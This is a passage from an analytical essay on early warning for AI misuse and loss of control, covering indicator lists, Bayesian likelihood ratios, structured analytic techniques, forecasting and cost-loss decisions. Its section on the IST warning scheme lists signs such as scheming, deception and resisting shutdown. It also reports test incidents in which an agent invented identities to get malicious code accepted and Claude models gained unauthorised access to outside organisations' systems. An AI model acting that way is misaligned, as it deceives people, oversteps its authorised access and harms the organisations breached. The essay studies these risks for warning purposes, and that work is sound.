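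The steps on the list are indicators. An indication is evidence that the adversary is taking one of those steps, such as a report that reservists have arrived at a certain barracks. The US military's dictionary, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, instead defines both terms as information about what an enemy may do. The distinction matters because a long list of alarming possibilities can feel like evidence even when none of them has happened.

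The number of indicators ticked on a list is a poor measure of whether an attack is coming. Even before a major war, a country takes only some of the steps on a long list, and its opponents detect only some of those. If a list has 40 indicators, the adversary takes 12 of the steps and analysts notice 5, seven-eighths of the list would be blank even though an army was about to attack. Analysts have to judge what the steps they detect mean in combination. A chronology can help by ordering events by when they happened, since reports may arrive weeks late and in the wrong order. It can reveal that several odd developments began at about the same time.

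Early lists also sorted the steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations. Analysts largely gave up this sorting because attackers didn't keep to the timetable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army did all its preparation in a few days. Misuse of AI has also happened out of order. Spies automated most of a real attack before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack on its own.

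Even when it works, the method shows only that an attack is becoming more likely. Wirtz thinks it went out of fashion because policymakers and the public came to expect predictions of who would attack, where and when. If nobody is known to have misused a capability, a rising likelihood of attack may be the most that anyone can honestly report.

### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator is likely to appear if the threat is real and unlikely to appear otherwise. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

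likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the sign if the threat is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the threat is not real

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain group is preparing an attack, which is odds of 1 to 19. A report then arrives that the group has bought some unusual equipment. If 80% of groups preparing such an attack would buy it, and 20% of harmless groups would too, the likelihood ratio is 4. Another report reveals that the group is trying to recruit a specialist, which 60% of attackers and 20% of harmless groups would do, giving a ratio of 3. If the two signs are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by both ratios:

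1 × 4 × 3 to 19 = 12 to 19, or about 39%

Independence here means that attackers who buy the equipment are no more likely than other attackers to recruit a specialist, and that the same is true among harmless groups.

Now suppose the report about the specialist was a garbled version of the report about the equipment. The analyst then has only one indication, so the odds are 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. Grabo calls it false confirmation when the same information arrives from sources that seem independent but share an origin. It is a constant hazard in a crisis and an easy mistake to make with AI, since a company's disclosure of one incident can produce dozens of news stories.

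The calculation also shows why a few strong signs can matter more than many weak ones. Five independent signs with a ratio of 1.1 each would raise the 5% estimate only to about 8%, while a single sign with a ratio of 20 would raise it to about 51%. Grabo recommends Bayes' theorem, the rule behind these calculations, partly because analysts who use it must weigh each piece of evidence separately, including any they would rather ignore.

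A sign that most attackers show is also informative when it is missing. If the group has not bought the equipment, and the analyst would have known if it had, the estimate falls from 5% to about 1.3%. A rarer sign, which 8% of attackers and 2% of harmless groups show, also has a ratio of 4. But its absence lowers the estimate only to 4.7%, because most attackers don't show it either.

The ratios are guesses, because there are no past cases from which to measure them for an attack that nobody has carried out. If the ratios in the example were 2 and 1.5, the answer would be 14% instead of 39%, and if they were 8 and 6, it would be 72%. The final percentage therefore deserves little trust. The exercise is still useful because two analysts who disagree can find out whether they differ on the starting estimate, how attackers behave, or how often harmless people do the same thing.

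### The Institute for Security and Technology's scheme

Computer security specialists adapted the method before anyone applied it to AI. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) saw it as a way for NATO countries to anticipate attacks instead of mostly reacting to them. INSA, an association of American intelligence and security organisations, recommends that a company decide which of its assets matter most, work out how someone might attack them, and break each expected attack into indicators it can monitor continuously. Both the paper and INSA's advice dealt with human attackers.

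The scheme that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, is about loss of control. In that scenario, an AI system exceeds its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or return it to a safe state. The seven indicators are all things a model might do:

- scheme, by secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to obey
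- deceive people
- manipulate people or coordinate with other AI systems to get around human control
- resist shutdown or correction
- acquire resources without permission
- competently pursue a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drift gradually away from safe behaviour

The warning levels depend mainly on where the indications appear and how often:

| Level | Main criteria |
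|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several research findings of the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
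| 5 | Controls have failed and there is harm on a large scale |

The levels are meant to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene, according to IST's *Q&A*. When the scheme came out in February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was hard evidence of malicious use of AI but not yet of loss of control, and they took no position on which level currently applied.

Six months later, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to three sets of incidents. Two also appear in Easterly's article: the break-in at Hugging Face, and an agent's use of invented identities during AISI's own hacking tests to get malicious code accepted. Anthropic found the third set when it reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In every case, some safeguards were off, nobody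 was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

A different analyst could have chosen another level. IST found three indicators in the AISI case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Under the scheme, two indicators together can be enough for Level 3, and three in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. But every incident began in a test, which points towards Level 1. IST chose Level 2 because the agents had acted on real systems and all the incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition. That is reasonable, but the scale won't resolve many disagreements if it can support such different answers.

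Counting indicators also risks counting one act twice. Inventing a person to pressure someone is both deception and manipulation, so once an analyst has recorded the deception, recording the manipulation may add very little.

Much of the scheme's structure would also work for assessing misuse by people. Analysts could name the signs in advance, keep them separate from the evidence, and grade the evidence by whether it came from a test, an isolated real case or a repeated pattern. They could also record the conditions that made each incident possible, as IST did.

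The seven indicators mostly don't apply to misuse, because they describe a model that misbehaves. A model that helps a criminal may be doing what its user asked, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown, so the signs of misuse are mainly in what people do.

The levels also work best when small incidents come before large ones. If there are no small incidents in biology, the warning level could jump from 1 to 5.

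### A short list for misuse

The list below is the author's own illustration of what indicators for misuse might look like, and nobody has tested it.

| Indicator | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a test of a complete harmful task | The developer and outside evaluators | The model has improved at everything, including the legitimate version of the task |
| Access widens, for example because a model of similar ability becomes free to download | Almost anyone, unless the model was stolen | Ordinary commercial competition |
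| A hostile group shows interest in the capability | Intelligence services, police, researchers who follow criminal forums, and AI companies if the group uses their models | Boasting, curiosity, or a journalist or researcher posing as a criminal |
| Somebody tries to cause the harm and fails | The intended victim, police, or an AI company; sometimes nobody | An accident, a hoax or authorised security testing |
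| People trade tools made for the purpose | Forum researchers, police and security companies | Fraudsters selling tools that don't work, or professionals buying them to test their own defences |

A passed test and wider access both have likelihood ratios close to 1 as evidence that a particular group is planning an attack. They belong on the list because they change how many people are able to attack, and therefore the starting estimate. If the analyst in the earlier example had started from 1% instead of 5%, the same equipment and search for a specialist would have raised the estimate to 11%, not 39%.

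Interest from hostile groups can be much stronger evidence of intent, but only if the entry is specific. Some criminals are always interested in AI, so "criminals show interest" would always be ticked. "A group that has attacked hospitals before is paying for access to this capability" would rarely be ticked unless something was wrong. Trade in tools needs similar care. ARTEX began as a security-testing tool, so a sale is weak evidence of intent until somebody knows who the buyer is. Forum discussion also tends to increase when a new tool goes on sale, so ticks for trade and interest may have the same cause.

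No single organisation can see everything on this list. An AI company might notice suspicious requests without knowing that the police have already investigated the user for something else. Each would have one weak indication, and nobody would combine the two by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

### Where lists fail

A list based on past attacks works best if the next attack is similar. In August 1961, East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin. American analysts had studied the indications carefully, but these suggested that the Communists would cut off access to the city from the rest of East Germany. The preparations for the actual closure took place almost in front of Western patrols. For AI, a list modelled on Aum Shinrikyo would include recruiting scientists, buying land and spending millions of dollars, but someone working alone with a good model might do none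 of these things.

The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, recommends reassessing indicators regularly and paying attention to anomalies, since the early clues to a surprise are often isolated and irregular. It also distinguishes between sudden hostile acts by one actor, shocks from the breakdown of a complex system, and slow transformations such as an industrial revolution. Indicator lists are best suited to hostile acts, because somebody plans them and has to take certain steps. The spread of a dangerous AI capability is more like a slow transformation, because people can see it happening and still badly misjudge how much it will change.

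Adversaries may also learn what is on the list. Suppose attackers find out that investigators are watching for the unusual equipment, and the share who buy it openly falls from 80% to 20%. Harmless groups still buy it 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1 and the purchase no longer helps distinguish attackers from harmless groups. An analyst who doesn't know about the change will be wrongly reassured when a group doesn't buy the equipment. Attackers can also stage false preparations to wear out the people watching them. Keeping the list secret helps a little, but makes it harder for AI companies, hospitals and foreign governments to look for the same things. Steps that an attacker can't avoid, even when someone is watching, make better indicators. A biological attacker, for example, needs some kind of laboratory. It is harder to think of a step that a hacker can't avoid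 and that others could observe before the attack reaches the victim's network.

AI can make a step unnecessary or hide it. A plot that once needed a specialist may now need only a model, which removes the search for a recruit and the chance that the recruit will tell the police. Someone who questions a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. Preparation can also become too short to catch. The theft of login details that Google described took under six hours, so a council that met once a week would probably have learned about it afterwards. For every entry on the list, analysts should ask whether an attacker with the best available model would still have to take that step, and ask again whenever a better model comes out.

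AI also creates new steps for analysts to watch for. The hackers who automated a whole attack had to connect several AI agents, get access to commercial models and run a server, and they were discovered through the server. Indicator lists for hacking should probably include building such systems, which takes longer than the attacks.

### No agreed theory of warning

AI companies and governments that borrow this method will find no settled rules for using it. Proctor found surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence agencies about what warning is, and no underlying theory of how to do it. He reviewed the literature, consulted experts and sorted what they said into themes. From these he drew seven principles, including that a warning must leave time to act and must persuade its recipient.

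Proctor also divides warning into four functions. *Exploratory warning* looks for new threats, to guide strategy and spending. *Transition warning* closely monitors particular threats so that leaders can carry out plans in time. *Dynamic warning* helps commanders position their forces during a crisis, and *explicit warning* gets the message to someone with the authority to respond. Indicator lists mainly serve transition warning. Capability tests fit better under exploratory warning, which has to come first because analysts can't list the steps towards an attack until someone has imagined it.

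This is a sensible way to divide the work. Under it, an AI company that tests its models thoroughly but monitors nobody would be doing only part of the job. But Proctor built his theory from what practitioners and scholars already believed, and they could all be wrong about the same thing. His principles also don't specify how strong the indications must be before an analyst should issue a warning.

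## Structured methods and the evidence that they reduce bias

Analysts who use the same indicator list and read the same reports can still reach different conclusions because they started with different views. Structured analytic techniques are meant to limit this by making analysts write down their reasoning in a fixed form. American agencies treated the techniques as optional until the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. A 2004 law then required agencies to use them, and most training courses for analysts now teach them. Agencies adopted them largely because they looked sensible, and hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

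### Four common biases

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, contributed most to the case for these techniques. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 about how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. Four of the errors that worry intelligence agencies are directly relevant to judging unused capabilities.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief, or to give it more weight. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of US Army analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received three batches of reports, each supporting the two most likely routes equally. Their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had picked, and they sometimes treated contrary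 reports as deliberate deception, as analysts also did with Iraq in 2002.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first estimate. Someone who decided in 2023 that chatbots were of little use to attackers may revise that view slightly with each new model and still rate the latest ones as far less useful to attackers than the evidence suggests.

*Availability* means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book, Heuer accepts that this saves time but wants analysts to notice when they are doing it. Aum Shinrikyo is easier to remember than the groups that gave up quietly.

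Goldstein and Sastry use the term mirroring for the assumption that an adversary would behave as the analyst would. Intelligence analysts usually call this *mirror imaging*.

These biases can distort estimates in either direction. A vivid attack can make people overestimate a threat, while a long period without attacks can anchor them to a low estimate.

### Assumption checks, devil's advocates and red teams

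The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* describes several techniques simpler than the analysis of competing hypotheses. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what has to be true for their judgement to hold and question each item. Analysts who judge that nobody is misusing a model are probably assuming that the company would notice misuse, and that an attacker would use the company's service rather than a downloaded model.

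*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper that did this well. The paper set out four assumptions behind a widely shared view, the evidence for and against each, and what would follow if one was wrong. It also examined whether any of them had once been true but no longer was. That check suits AI, because an assumption about what beginners can't do may stop being true when the next model is released. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of Heuer's book, urges particular care with assumptions about what another country sees as its interests.

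A devil's advocate builds the best possible case against the prevailing view. Betts doubted that this would work for long, and the research that Artner and colleagues cite gives his doubt some support. In that research, devil's advocacy didn't necessarily make people reconsider, and sometimes left them more confident in their original view. One likely reason is that everybody knows the advocate is playing a part.

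In red team analysis, which is different from red-teaming a model, analysts try to reproduce how an adversary would think about a problem. It is the most direct remedy for mirror imaging. A red team for ransomware might include former police officers who have interviewed gang members and could make a better-informed guess about whether a gang would bother with a new tool.

### Why has no misuse been seen?

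In the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts score each piece of evidence against every rival explanation and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. To see how this works, take the question of why nobody is known to have used a leading AI model to prepare a biological attack. There are at least five possible answers:

- the model doesn't help enough
- nobody who is able to do it is willing
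- other obstacles remain, such as materials and practical skill
- safeguards stop people
- it is happening unseen

The next steps are to list the evidence and build a table. The scores below run from −2 (the evidence is very hard to reconcile with the explanation) to 2 (it fits very well), and 0 means the evidence counts little for or against the explanation. The scores are illustrative, and a specialist might change several.

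| Evidence | Too little help | Nobody willing | Other obstacles | Safeguards | Unseen misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no publicly known case | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Models beat experts on written virology questions | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Few beginners finished the 2025 laboratory trial, with or without models whose safeguards were off | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Anthropic blocked five scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
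| Anyone can download capable models that no company monitors | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum of the negative scores** | **−1** | **−1** | **0** | **−2** | **0** |

The lack of a known case gets the same score in every column, so it doesn't help analysts choose between the explanations, and analysts using the method are supposed to delete it. It is also the fact that people in this debate cite most often. Each of the other rows counts against at least one explanation. For example, the laboratory trial counts against the safeguards explanation, because beginners with unguarded models should have done much better than the others if safeguards were the main obstacle.

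Only the negative scores count towards the total. Heuer reasoned that evidence often fits several explanations, so a long list of supporting facts may prove very little. Under this rule, "other obstacles" and "unseen misuse" tie for first place.

The next step is to check how much the result depends on a few items. If the blocked scientists had innocent aims, the −1 against "nobody willing" disappears and three explanations tie. If beginners with the models of late 2026 would do far better than those in the 2025 trial, the trial no longer counts against safeguards. Two of the four useful rows therefore depend on unpublished facts.

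The tie also shows a weakness in the method. "Unseen misuse" scores well because almost nothing could contradict it. Adding the positive scores doesn't help, since "unseen misuse" would then win 5 to 4. American analysts had the same problem with Iraq, because almost no search could disprove the belief that it had hidden weapons.

What the table lacks is any estimate of how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose an analyst starts with 35% each for "nobody willing" and "other obstacles", 15% for "too little help", 10% for "safeguards" and 5% for "unseen misuse", which already allows for the chance that somebody would have noticed. If each negative point halves an explanation's weight, the results are:

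| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other obstacles | 35% | 52% |
| Nobody willing | 35% | 26% |
| Too little help | 15% | 11% |
| Unseen misuse | 5% | 7% |
| Safeguards | 10% | 4% |

The two explanations that tied are now 45 percentage points apart. The starting figures are guesses, but leaving them out means treating all five explanations as equally likely, which is probably a worse guess.

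Another difficulty is that the explanations overlap. If hardly anyone is willing and the practical work is also very hard, removing either barrier alone might change nothing, so there is no single "main reason" to identify using the table. Estimating each barrier separately would suit this question better.

The last step of the procedure is to list future evidence that could change the answer. For "unseen misuse", a company could have biologists read a random sample of the conversations its filters let through. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would put the share of harmful conversations below about 0.1%. On a service with ten million such conversations a year, up to about 10,000 could still be harmful. The sample would therefore be good evidence against widespread misuse but almost no evidence against misuse by a single careful user.

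### What happened when people tried the method

The best known early test is usually cited as Lehner and colleagues (2008), but Cheikes and colleagues had already described it in their 2004 report. The researchers gave 24 employees of a research company the case of an explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among three suggested causes: a loading accident, static electricity and sabotage. Half used the analysis of competing hypotheses.

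The measure of bias was the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause and how strongly they then rated new evidence as supporting it. An unbiased reader would score about zero.

| Participants | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

The technique seemed to help inexperienced participants a great deal. It had no detectable effect on experienced participants, who had shown less bias to begin with, and it didn't significantly reduce anchoring across all 24 participants. The result for inexperienced participants is statistically significant but deserves caution, because it rests on 12 people and the significance test counted each of them nine times. People using the technique also rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated it at the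 end, so the timing may explain some of the difference. Nobody has established why the gun exploded, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone got closer to the truth.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, later tested the technique on a problem with a right answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to use the technique or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

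| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered all 12 attributes | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of which attributes separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of the 9 who could be assessed |

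The technique made analysts more thorough but not more accurate. Random guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time, so neither group did well.

The population shares help explain why. The captive was most likely to belong to the Conda tribe, at 46%, and least likely to belong to the Acanda, at 8%. His attributes fit both tribes about equally well, so Conda was nearly six times as likely because it is six times as large. The technique has no step for using such base rates, and few of the analysts who had just learned it used them. Base rates matter even more in real work on rare attacks.

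The same analysts also gave a percentage for each tribe. The four figures should add up to 100%, but on average they came to 177% with the technique and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with the technique and 21 without. These differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points better with the technique to 11 points worse, so the experiment doesn't show that the technique does harm, but a large benefit on this sort of problem is unlikely.

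Only five of the 25 analysts followed the instruction to ignore supporting evidence, and 19 counted both supporting and contradicting evidence. The experiment arguably tested a half-day course more than the technique itself, but many working analysts get the same training. Counting supporting evidence may also have been sensible. Under the official rule, an explanation that four facts strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2, so it loses to an explanation with no support and one mild objection, which scores −1.

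Other tests have produced no better results. An experiment with the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give evidence more or less weight depending on when it arrived. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) found that people using the technique treated some evidence as more informative than it was, and concluded that the results didn't support claims that the technique improves probability estimates. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person student teams that all used a group version. Every kind of team still showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in teams whose members initially agreed, which suggests that choosing people who disagree may matter more than giving them a matrix.

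The one favourable result on accuracy comes from a study from 2000. According to Artner and colleagues, it found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' answers to one problem but had little effect on another. A review of 12 core techniques called the evidence for the analysis of competing hypotheses highly credible. That was too generous even then, because the studies were so small, and it is harder to defend after the British experiments.

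However, the two main experiments gave people the possible explanations in advance, so they couldn't test whether the technique makes analysts write down explanations they would prefer not to consider, which may be its best feature. Before the invasion of Iraq, a blank column headed "Saddam has destroyed his weapons" might have helped analysts more than any of the scores. The little direct evidence isn't encouraging. In a study of 27 junior engineers that Dhami and colleagues cite, users of the technique didn't consistently come up with more explanations than people using two other methods.

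### Reports that used the techniques

Artner and colleagues judged 63 finished reports from American intelligence agencies against the agencies' own standards, such as whether analysts separated assumptions from conclusions. About a quarter of the reports clearly relied on a structured technique. Those reports covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while in the others, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue.

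This is weak evidence that the techniques help. Most of the reports that used a technique laid out alternative scenarios, and a report with several scenarios is bound to cover more outcomes than one without. None openly used the analysis of competing hypotheses. The reviewers didn't check whether the reports turned out to be right. Artner and colleagues present the exercise as a trial run for a larger review.

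The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict one. That defence is reasonable, but an official who has read four vivid scenarios may still think that all of them are likely.

Many analysts don't use the techniques. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never did. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed mentioned that analysts find the techniques too slow, especially when deadlines are short.

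### The critics and the case for an audit trail

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made the main theoretical case against the techniques in 2018. They argued that most techniques push against a bias in only one direction, although people can err in either. A devil's advocate helps an analyst who is too confident, but an analyst who is rightly 90% confident will do worse after being talked down to 70%. This could plausibly happen, because a study of real strategic forecasts found that intelligence analysts were underconfident.

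Dhami and colleagues also argue that the matrix can lead to inconsistent scoring. Analysts must enter 25 scores for the five explanations, and they could apply a vague word like "consistent" differently each time. Dhami and colleagues think their results support this, since only one of the 25 analysts who used the matrix scored the evidence by the same standard throughout.

Mattis (2016), in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, complained that improving analysts' methods had become an industry living off the intelligence services. Methods can't replace knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory can fill in every cell of the matrix above without knowing whether the scores are any good.

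Defenders reply that the techniques let others inspect the reasoning. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave "an audit trail". Artner and colleagues add that readers who can see the assumptions can try different ones. This would be valuable for AI companies, whose judgements that a model is safe to release are often hard for outsiders to check.

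The British experiment gives some support to both sides. With the technique, 16 of 25 analysts reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix. In the group without it, Dhami and colleagues could make the comparison for only 16 of 25 analysts, and all 16 matched. So the technique didn't increase the number of analysts whose reasoning could be checked and matched their conclusion. But when the matrix and the conclusion disagreed, a reviewer could at least see the mismatch and ask about it, which wasn't possible for the nine analysts in the other group whose reasoning couldn't be checked.

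Creating an audit trail is therefore a decent reason to write down explanations, evidence and assumptions, but not a good reason to trust the totals at the bottom of the matrix.

### Training, correcting and averaging

Critics of the techniques usually recommend methods that deal with probabilities directly. One is to teach analysts Bayes' theorem, preferably with counts of cases instead of percentages. An analyst who pictures 1,000 groups, of which 50 are planning an attack, is less likely to forget the other 950. In one study, this kind of training made intelligence analysts' probabilities more consistent. Dhami and colleagues also mention a video game that taught players about confirmation bias and gave them feedback on their mistakes. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months.

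Another approach corrects analysts' figures afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives the five explanations for the lack of misuse probabilities of 30%, 40%, 50%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 150%. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 20%, 30%, 40%, 10% and 0%, which is the nearest set of figures that adds up to 100%, measured by ordinary geometric distance.

On the tribes problem, this correction cut the 50 analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all their corrected figures cut the error to 9. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures had been more consistent didn't help.

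These gains are larger than any that structured techniques have produced, but they are partly mechanical. Correcting and averaging remove extreme errors, so they improved even random numbers. More impressively, averaging also steadily improved the order in which analysts ranked the tribes. It didn't do this for random numbers, so this improvement reflects what the analysts knew.

Both steps need care when one possibility is unlikely but serious. In the example above, the correction reduced the fifth explanation, unseen misuse, from 10% to zero. Scaling all the figures down in proportion would have left it at about 7%. The choice of average can also change the result nearly ninefold. If four experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 2.8%, the median is 0.55% and the geometric mean is 0.32%. The experiment on tribes doesn't show which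 of these to use.

Language models make it easy to collect more estimates, as Murray and colleagues did with their simulated experts. A model could also fill in a matrix many times to show which scores change between attempts, which would deal with some of the inconsistency. But averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If every answer shares half of the variance in the errors, even an unlimited number of answers would cut the typical error by only about 30%. Fifty answers from one model may therefore be less useful than three from people who know different things.

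### Forecasting events that may never happen

The strongest evidence that people can improve at prediction comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team, found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 11%. Working in teams also helped, as did grouping the best forecasters together.

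The organisers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast received a penalty of 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Across a hundred questions, these scores separate good forecasters from bad ones quite well.

Scoring forecasters works in tournaments because most of the questions resolved within a year and many had uncertain answers. It works badly for a catastrophe. If one forecaster gives it a 0.3% chance in a given year and another gives it 1.5%, and nothing happens, their penalties differ by about 0.0002. Forecasters can learn from feedback that their 70% should have been 60%, but not whether their 1% should have been 0.1%. Some useful habits probably carry over, such as starting from a base rate and changing one's mind in small steps, but nobody has shown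 that tournament winners are good at very small probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tried to estimate such a probability in a 2025 study of AI and biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With stronger safeguards on models and checks on people who order synthetic DNA, it fell to about 0.4%.

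The experts also forecast when models would reach that level, and most expected it after 2030. Tests with SecureBio indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. Most of the experts' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, even though the question was in their own field.

This mistake doesn't show that 1.5% is too low. The experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be very helpful in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial with beginners gives some reason to doubt that. Someone who had seen both results might reasonably choose a lower figure than 1.5% for 2025 models and a higher one for 2026 models.

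A few years without such an epidemic would tell us little about which estimate of the risk is right. Three years without one would have a 99% chance if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and a 96% chance if it were 1.5%. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. But forecasters can test predictions about earlier steps, such as when a model will let beginners finish laboratory work that they couldn't finish without it, or when the first failed attempt will become known. These predictions resolve soon enough for people to learn from them, and the error about the virology test shows that they have much to learn.

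## Deciding when to act on an uncertain judgement

Companies and governments often have to decide what to do about a dangerous capability before anyone can estimate its risk well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

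### The cost-loss rule

People who rely on weather forecasts face a simpler version of this choice. A fruit grower who hears that there might be a frost can pay to heat the orchard or risk losing the crop. Heating costs the same whether or not the frost comes. Doing nothing costs, on average, the probability of frost times the value of the crop. The grower should therefore heat the orchard when

probability of the loss > cost of acting ÷ loss prevented

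By this rule, a $50 million measure that would fully prevent a $10 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 0.5%. If the measure works only half the time, it prevents $5 billion of losses on average when the threat is real, so the chance has to be above 1%.

Decision-makers should weigh everything people would give up under a measure, such as useful research that a restriction would stop, against only the harm that this particular measure would prevent. If attackers could do the same damage with another model, restricting the first one would prevent almost none of it, so the restriction would not be justified however likely an attack was.

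The rule often works without a precise probability. The four experts in the earlier example put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If the loss is $10 billion and each measure works half the time, a $250,000 measure is worth taking when the chance is above 0.005%, and all four estimates are. A $2 billion measure needs a chance above 40%, which is higher than any of the estimates. The experts' disagreement matters for a $50 million measure, because its threshold is 1%. That measure is worth taking if we use the ordinary average of their estimates, 2.8%, but not if we use the median, 0.55%. More research into the probability is worth most in cases like this one, where it could change the decision.

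### Where the rule breaks down

Estimates for an attack that nobody has tried may differ a thousandfold and all be wrong. Applying the rule then means comparing an exact threshold with a guess, and people who already know what they want to do can choose a guess that supports it.

Extreme losses cause a different problem, because they can seem to justify almost any measure. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a bit less than the world economy produces in a year, a fully effective $50 million measure is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above one in two million. Nobody can tell that chance from one in 200 million, so even conflicting measures would qualify, such as banning a model and giving it to every hospital to test the hospital's defences. An official with a limited budget would do better to compare how much of the loss each measure prevents per dollar. If the measures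 address the same attack, its probability cancels out of the comparison.

The basic rule also assumes a single choice between acting now and never acting. That assumption suits the release of model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, poorly because nobody can take them back once they are out. Suppose a release would bring $500 million in benefits but carry a 2% chance of enabling a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $200 million, so release looks worthwhile, with an expected net gain of $300 million.

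But the company could first offer the model only through its own service for six months. Suppose this costs $60 million in delayed benefits and has an 80% chance of revealing the danger, if there is one. The expected net gain then rises to about $393 million, assuming the company keeps the weights private if it finds the danger, and ignoring any harm during the trial. Waiting is therefore better, even though immediate release passed the test. The same argument supports quick restrictions, provided that governments lift them when the evidence changes.

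### Thresholds that companies set in advance

AI companies make part of this decision early when they set capability thresholds in their safety policies, often called frameworks. This lets a company think about the danger before it has a finished product and a launch date, and have safeguards in place before the first misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability if it has a plausible and measurable connection to a severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not cause in the same way with older tools, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic training to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous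 new threat, or can complete the whole process itself with the right equipment. The hacking thresholds describe what the model can do without specifying a type of attacker. OpenAI learns from past misuse, but under its framework, new risks may also require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

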